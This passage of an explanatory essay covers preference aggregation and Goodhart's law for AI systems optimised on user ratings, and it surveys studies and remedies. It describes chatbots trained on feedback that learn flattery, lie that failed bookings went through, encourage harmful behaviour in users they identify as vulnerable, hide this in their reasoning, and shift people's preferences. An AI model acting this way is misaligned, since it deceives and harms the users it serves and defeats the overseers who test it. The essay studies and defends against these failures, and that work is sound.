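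In the example, such a model would give reply A 49.5% of the time and reply B 50.5%, for an average utility of 0.135, which is better than always giving B. The two papers differ because Gölz and colleagues consider a policy fully optimized for the highest score, whereas this model reproduces the mixture in the labels.

If labellers always pick what they prefer, each person's influence is her share of the labels. These shares take the place of the weights in Harsanyi's sum, so a company that recruits most of its labellers from one country has set the weights, whether or not anyone discussed it. The lottery has one advantage over adding scores, which is that nobody gains by exaggerating, but this is because it ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its loss compared with the best weighted sum has no upper limit in the worst case, though the loss was limited on the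 four datasets they examined.

### Floors and agreed standards

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximising a weighted sum, but they let a designer add floors that nobody's welfare may fall below. They show that this is equivalent to maximising

Σ (wᵢ + ηᵢ) uᵢ

where ηᵢ is extra weight that only people at their floor can receive. A floor of 5 in the timetable example would exclude C, which gives Ana 0. The plain sum would then choose A, and the range-normalised sum would choose B.

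Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Pooled training and maximising the sum each left some people worse off than if the model had picked between replies at random. Floors prevented this but lowered the average somewhat, and a small number of people accounted for the reduction. The researchers calculated these effects from 15 features of the replies, so a floor protects people only as far as those features capture what they care about. They leave open who should set the floors.

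In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the aim of aggregating everyone's preferences. They argue that preferences don't adequately represent people's values, some of which may not be measurable on a common scale. They would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant. The people affected by a system would negotiate its standards. Different systems could then serve different purposes, within limits that everyone has reason to accept.

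This approach is attractive where people don't need the same thing. Ana and Ben can each have an assistant that follows their own goals, provided that neither deceives or harms the other. It helps less with the timetable, because the club can have only one. The members might agree that any timetable must let each of them row, which rules out C if it clashes with Ana's job. They could also agree that nobody's work schedule should be public. Timetables A and B would probably both meet those standards, but the app would still need a rule for choosing between them.

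Negotiation also gives some members more weight than others, because those with free evenings can attend more meetings and confident ones speak more. But members can at least see and contest an agreement about what the app must never do, which is harder with weights that depend on who happened to label the data.

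## What happens when a system maximises the measure, and how to test for it

Suppose the rowing club's app scores each member's evenings, adds up the scores over the year and combines the totals across members by a rule they accept. A pilot study finds that the final number correlates with how well members' lives are going. But the study covered evenings from before the app was trained to maximise that number, and training pushes the app towards evenings unlike those.

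This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." As a general rule, that overstates the problem, because some measures stay useful even when a system optimises them hard. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that whether a measure stays useful depends mostly on its errors.

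### When harder selection still helps

Write the measured score as

M = W + E

where W is wellbeing and E is the error. Suppose both follow bell curves with an average of 0, and the error has nothing to do with wellbeing. The expected wellbeing of an option that scores m is then

m × variance of W / (variance of W + variance of E).

If wellbeing and measurement error have equal variance, an option measured at +4 has an expected wellbeing of +2. If the error variance is nine times the variance of wellbeing, the expected wellbeing is +0.4. High scores partly reflect lucky errors, and more so when the measure is noisier.

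This kind of error is disappointing but harmless. With both variances at 1, the best-scoring of 100 options has an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected wellbeing of about 1.8. For the best of 10,000, these rise to about 5.4 and 2.7. Expected wellbeing is always half the expected score, but it keeps rising as the app searches more options. The measure becomes less informative among the top options, where its correlation with wellbeing falls from 0.71 overall to about 0.30 in the best-scoring 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation tends to zero, but extremely slowly.

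Rare, huge errors are worse. Suppose the app ranks 10,000 possible evenings with a measure that is exactly right, except that a fault adds 10 points to the score of one evening in every thousand. The measure still correlates with wellbeing at 0.95, and the 100 top-scoring evenings have an average wellbeing of about 2.4. But the top ten are the evenings with faulty scores, and their average wellbeing is about 0, the same as for evenings picked at random.

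El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that errors with heavy tails, where extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve, can do the same. Wellbeing may stop rising with the measure, or fall as the measure rises further. They suggest that it can then be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the app could pick from the top 48% of options, and with 0.99, from the top 14%. Picking from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Even two measurements of the same person's life satisfaction, taken a month apart, don't correlate that well. The rule would be too strict for a measure whose errors don't have heavy tails.

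In these examples, wellbeing falls back to average at worst, because the errors are unrelated to it. If extreme errors are more common where wellbeing is low, maximising the measure can do unlimited harm, even when the errors average zero at every level of wellbeing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives a 2025 example in which maximising the measure drives the goal to its lowest possible value.

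A learning system can create this link between error and harm by itself. Suppose existing chatbots differ only in how many minutes of a ten-minute conversation they spend helping Ana, and each minute of help adds 1 point to both her rating and her wellbeing. Her rating and wellbeing then correlate perfectly across these chatbots. None of them has tried flattery, each minute of which adds 2 points to her rating and subtracts 0.5 from her wellbeing. If a chatbot that maximises her rating discovers flattery, it will flatter her for all ten minutes, producing a rating of 20 and a wellbeing of −5.

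### Mismeasurement, tampering and changed people

Training has taught the flattering chatbot to give replies that score higher than they should, while Ana and the rating button work as they did before. Meta's chatbot did the same when it answered a greeting with a goodbye. A more accurate measure reduces the problem, as does collecting new ratings that cover what the system has found.

A system tampers when it interferes with how the score is produced. The club's app could stop surveying members who seem unhappy, or record missing answers as tens. The blog post *Against maximizing happiness* compares manipulating people's emotions, without bringing them closer to their goals, to fighting global warming by tinkering with thermometers. The comparison fits a corrupted survey even better than it fits a drug, because a drug at least changes how someone feels. Engineers can prevent much tampering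 by ordinary means, such as having a separate system choose whom to survey and store the answers.

The app can also change Ana rather than the measure. If it lowers her ambitions, she may truthfully report that she is more satisfied. Hibbard admitted this error in his own proposal. Better questions and a secure database won't help, because her answer is true. Forbidding all change wouldn't work either, since people go to teachers, coaches and therapists to change.

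### Whose standard should judge the change

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function scores every step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same person may then score the same action differently after their state of mind changes.

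In one example, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. He scores his first exposure to conspiracy material at −100, but once he believes it, he scores each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him the material gives the same total after two steps and 100 points more after three. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen will therefore convert him if it plans far enough ahead. Before he was converted, he would have wanted the system never to show him such material.

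Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging what the system did:

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person as she is at each moment | rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | the person as she is at the end | ignores any objections she had earlier |
| Initial | the person as she was at the start | can lock in views she would have outgrown |
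| Natural shifts | the person as she would have become without the system | gives up on helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | the person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of her changes alone | may permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | the person now, for one step only | still rewards quick tricks |
| Privileged | one chosen version of the person | someone has to choose the version |
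| Unambiguous desirability | every version she could become | may permit only inaction |

The initial standard gives a system no incentive to change the preferences used to evaluate it, but it can reward the system for making someone miserable. A man's greatest ambition might be to become a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

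Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out forms of influence that take many steps, and it makes others not worth the reward lost at first. But clickbait brings reward immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead takes into account the later loss of users' trust in its recommendations. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

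The last standard in the table allows a policy only if every version of the person prefers it to having no system at all. If Ana dreaded early training, wanted to stop dreading it and is now glad she has, the standard would permit the app to help her get used to it. It would forbid the app from talking her out of racing so that she is content on the sofa, because the earlier Ana would object. A satisfaction survey would record that change as a success, because the later Ana has no complaint.

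When versions of a person disagree more deeply, this standard often leaves the system with no action it may take. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single standard will work everywhere, though they note that people help one another acceptably without one. For Ana's app, a reasonable rule would be to ask before trying to change her goals, and to count later satisfaction as a gain only if she had agreed to the kind of change that produced it. This rule would miss changes too gradual for anyone to ask about. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system slowly moves people's preferences towards commercially or politically valuable ones while appearing to serve them.

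### What simulated users showed in 2024

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot trained on users' ratings learns to harm them. They used language models as the users, since running this test on real people would be hard to justify. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. It discussed users' personal problems, made bookings for them, advised on risky actions or answered political questions.

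The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains on separate good and bad examples, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. Training then made the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations more likely and the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. The updated chatbot started the next round.

When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When the booking tool failed, it told users their booking had gone through, or tried to discourage them from travelling. The ratings rewarded each of these, since users dislike bad news and couldn't see the tool's error message.

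The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. The chatbot could read background notes that described these users as gullible or overdependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest properly. It also did this in a version without notes calling them gullible.

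Harm to a small share of users barely changes the average. If a chatbot lowered the life satisfaction of 2% of its users by 5 points and left everyone else unaffected, the average would fall by 0.1. As with the chatbot trial described earlier, detecting that drop would take about 6,300 people in each group. Fewer than ten in each group would be enough if the test included only the affected 2%, but the engineer would first have to identify them. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 of the conversations with Claude that they examined.

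The obvious precautions worked poorly. Mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the chatbot's results on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either, because it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

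Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from tampering, which would change what users want more deeply and lastingly. Their experiments are therefore evidence that training finds cases that the measure gets wrong, and weaker evidence that it changes people. They also wrote the prompts that made some users exploitable, and they call their advice scenario unrealistic. The experiments show what training may do if such users exist, but not how common they are.

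### What later experiments added

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these scenarios and trained 11 models with half of the users exploitable. In the therapy scenario, larger models learned to exploit vulnerable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). In the general advice and politics scenarios, larger models learned to exploit them more (correlations of 0.81 and 0.72).

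The therapy chatbot's instructions gave it a therapist's role and described the user's vulnerability, whereas the chatbot in the advice scenario had to infer from someone's writing style that she wanted validation. When the researchers changed the advice scenario step by step to resemble the therapy scenario, the effect of model size became closer to the effect in the therapy scenario. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning and also to be better at detecting a hint they can exploit.

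A model's behaviour before training was a poor predictor of how exploitative it would be afterwards. One mid-sized model started with no measurable exploitation and ended up worse than two smaller ones. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict the outcome either. A sycophancy benchmark was the exception, but it predicted the outcome well only in the advice scenario. All 11 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so size may have a different effect in today's leading systems.

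In these experiments, the model had some way to recognise exploitable users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model mostly has no way to recognise them. They trained a model to be empathetic, using the emotional reactions of simulated users as the reward, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of which Reddit readers had judged to be the poster's fault.

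Before training, the model endorsed about 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training raised that figure by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users, and did not change it when none of them wanted validation. Asking for honesty ("if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly") made no measurable difference. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by about 11 points with the request and 13 without it.

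The model could still tell posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but it had lowered its threshold for endorsing anyone. Before training, it endorsed 61% of the posters who weren't at fault. On the usual bell-curve model of such judgements, if the threshold fell far enough for the model to endorse 75% of them, it would also endorse about 49% of those at fault.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model behaved more like the one from 2024. It endorsed nearly everyone who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed the others less than before. A system may flatter only the people who reward flattery if it can identify them, and may otherwise flatter everybody a little more. Targeted flattery does more harm to fewer people, while general flattery reaches people who explicitly asked for the truth.

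### Checking the measure before training

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brings the social sciences' methods for checking measures to computer science. It covers reliability and distinguishes several aspects of construct validity. A measure should look plausible, cover everything that belongs to the construct, agree with other measures of the same thing, and differ from measures of other things. It should also predict outcomes that the construct ought to affect.

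For the club's app, that means comparing its score with members' survey answers and with reports from people who know them. The score shouldn't depend on reply length or how wealthy a member sounds. It should also predict later events, such as whether Ana is still rowing in the spring and whether she and Ben are on speaking terms.

The last aspect on Jacobs and Wallach's list is consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the measure. It is the most important for training and the hardest to check in advance. A score that passes every other test on last year's conversations can still fail after a chatbot has spent a month learning to raise it.

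Measures can also agree with each other without measuring wellbeing. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) accept that a wellbeing measure should be judged on many kinds of evidence, but argue that in practice researchers rely on a narrow range of correlations and avoid theorising about what wellbeing is. Suppose half of the variation in both Ana's ratings and her scores on a satisfaction questionnaire comes from how flattered she feels, and the rest is independent noise. The two will correlate at 0.5 although neither contains any information about her wellbeing.

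An engineer can partly answer this criticism by deciding beforehand which results would count against the measure. If she thinks friendship is part of wellbeing, she should count it against the measure if the score rises when Ana stops seeing her friend Ben, even if the score agrees with three questionnaires. She then has to defend a view of wellbeing, which is uncomfortable, but a purely statistical validation would have hidden the fact that she was choosing one.

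### Testing the trained system

The engineer should keep at least one measure out of training. Suppose training raises a chatbot's predicted ratings by 4 points, and a held-out measure on the same scale rises by 2. Ordinary noise could produce that gap. If the held-out measure instead falls by 1, the chatbot has probably learned to earn ratings without helping people. A fall in the correlation between the two measures is weaker evidence of this problem, because even harmless noise lowers the correlation among top-scoring replies.

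The held-out measure needs different weaknesses from the one used in training. A predicted thumbs-up and a satisfaction question straight after the chat have too many weaknesses in common. A survey weeks later or a friend's report would be better. But even a later survey can miss harm that people don't recognise. Sharma and colleagues found signs in about one conversation in 2,000 that a user had acted on a false belief the AI had supported. Most of these users expressed continued belief, not regret, so they might well have rated the AI highly.

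A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose 20 versions of a chatbot are equally good, and chance shifts each one's survey average by about 0.05 points. The version with the highest average will then seem about 0.09 points better than it is. An engineer who picks versions this way every month is slowly training on the survey. She can use one measure to choose versions and keep another for occasional audits.

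To find out whether the system itself affects wellbeing, she needs a randomised trial that includes people who don't use it. She should assign people rather than conversations, because a conversation on Monday can affect how someone feels on Thursday. In the rowing club, she should assign whole crews. If Ana gets the app and her crewmate Ben doesn't, bad advice to Ana about Ben would lower Ben's wellbeing too and make the app look better by comparison.

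Trials should measure how a system tries to influence people as well as the outcome. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether participants' beliefs and behaviour change. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a model was manipulative, because manipulative messages can fail and honest ones can change people's minds.

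Every update needs new tests, because the mix of users can change even if the code doesn't, and because changes that look harmless separately can cause problems together, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-4o. Testing on a fixed set of old conversations isn't enough because, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out, it can't detect feedback between an algorithm and the people it influences.

Some simple tests follow from the simulated-user experiments. An engineer can give the chatbot the same problem from a dependent user and an independent one, and compare the advice. She can also include users who are in the wrong and ask for honesty. In Zhang and colleagues' study, this comparison revealed the model's lower bar for endorsement, which the standard sycophancy and empathy benchmarks largely missed.

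In 2020, the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing a product's wider effects on wellbeing. It recommends that developers work out whom a system affects, choose wellbeing indicators, collect data on them, use the results to improve the system, and repeat this throughout the system's life. The indicators cover areas such as life satisfaction, feelings, health, work, community and the environment. Measuring such a wide range could reveal that an app makes its users happier but their neighbours' lives worse. However, IEEE 7010 sets no pass mark, and a change in an indicator doesn't show that the system caused it. If developers trained the system on the indicators, they could also no longer use them as an independent check.

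### How far the remedies go

Penalties, such as those in the artificial conscience described earlier, can replace some of the maximisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a penalty on replies that agree with users' false claims, set so that training doesn't make such agreement more common. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Suppose a frank reply gets a reward of 0.6, open flattery 0.9 and subtle flattery 0.8. If a penalty of 0.4 is applied only to open flattery, its reward falls to 0.5 and subtle flattery has the highest reward.

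Penalties have given mixed results. When Zhang and colleagues penalised endorsement of users who wanted to reflect on a problem, the model endorsed people less after one training run and more after another. Their other penalties were also inconsistent, and they don't recommend any of them. They suggest checking the mix of users, or adding users who reward a challenge, which addresses the source of the bias, but they didn't test that remedy.

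Using several measures helps as long as their errors differ. In the bell-curve example with equal variances, an option measured at +4 has an expected wellbeing of +2. If +4 is the average of four measures with independent errors, the expected wellbeing is +3.2. But if half of each measure's error variance comes from a shared source, such as a liking for flattery, the expected wellbeing is only about +2.5, and adding more such measures could not raise it above +2.7. Averaging also lets a high score on one measure offset a poor score on another, so an engineer may prefer to require that no measure falls.

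She can also limit how strongly the system maximises the measure, by stopping training early, keeping the system close to its original version or choosing at random among high-scoring options. In the example with the faulty evenings, choosing at random from the top 100 gives an average wellbeing of about 2.4, while choosing from the top ten gives about 0. Nobody knows beforehand where the faults begin, so she has to use the held-out measure to decide when to stop.

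The direction in which a system moves from its original version matters more than the distance. Zhang and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far, and those trained with more validation-seekers still endorsed people more. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that the training method also matters. Reinforcing only the replies a model readily produces keeps some of the protection from its safety training, whereas selecting rare, highly rated replies can bypass it.

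The remaining remedy is to treat the reward as uncertain. Suppose an unfamiliar activity scores +4 for Ana on a measure whose error variance is nine times the variance in wellbeing, and a familiar one scores +1.5 with the two variances equal. Expected wellbeing is then 0.4 for the unfamiliar activity and 0.75 for the familiar one, so the app should suggest the familiar one, or ask Ana before trying the other. If every option had the same error variance, the correction would shrink all the scores equally and leave their order unchanged. The correction also depends on knowing how large the errors are, which an engineer can estimate only from what the app has already done, so the estimate will be least reliable when the app starts raising its score in a new way.
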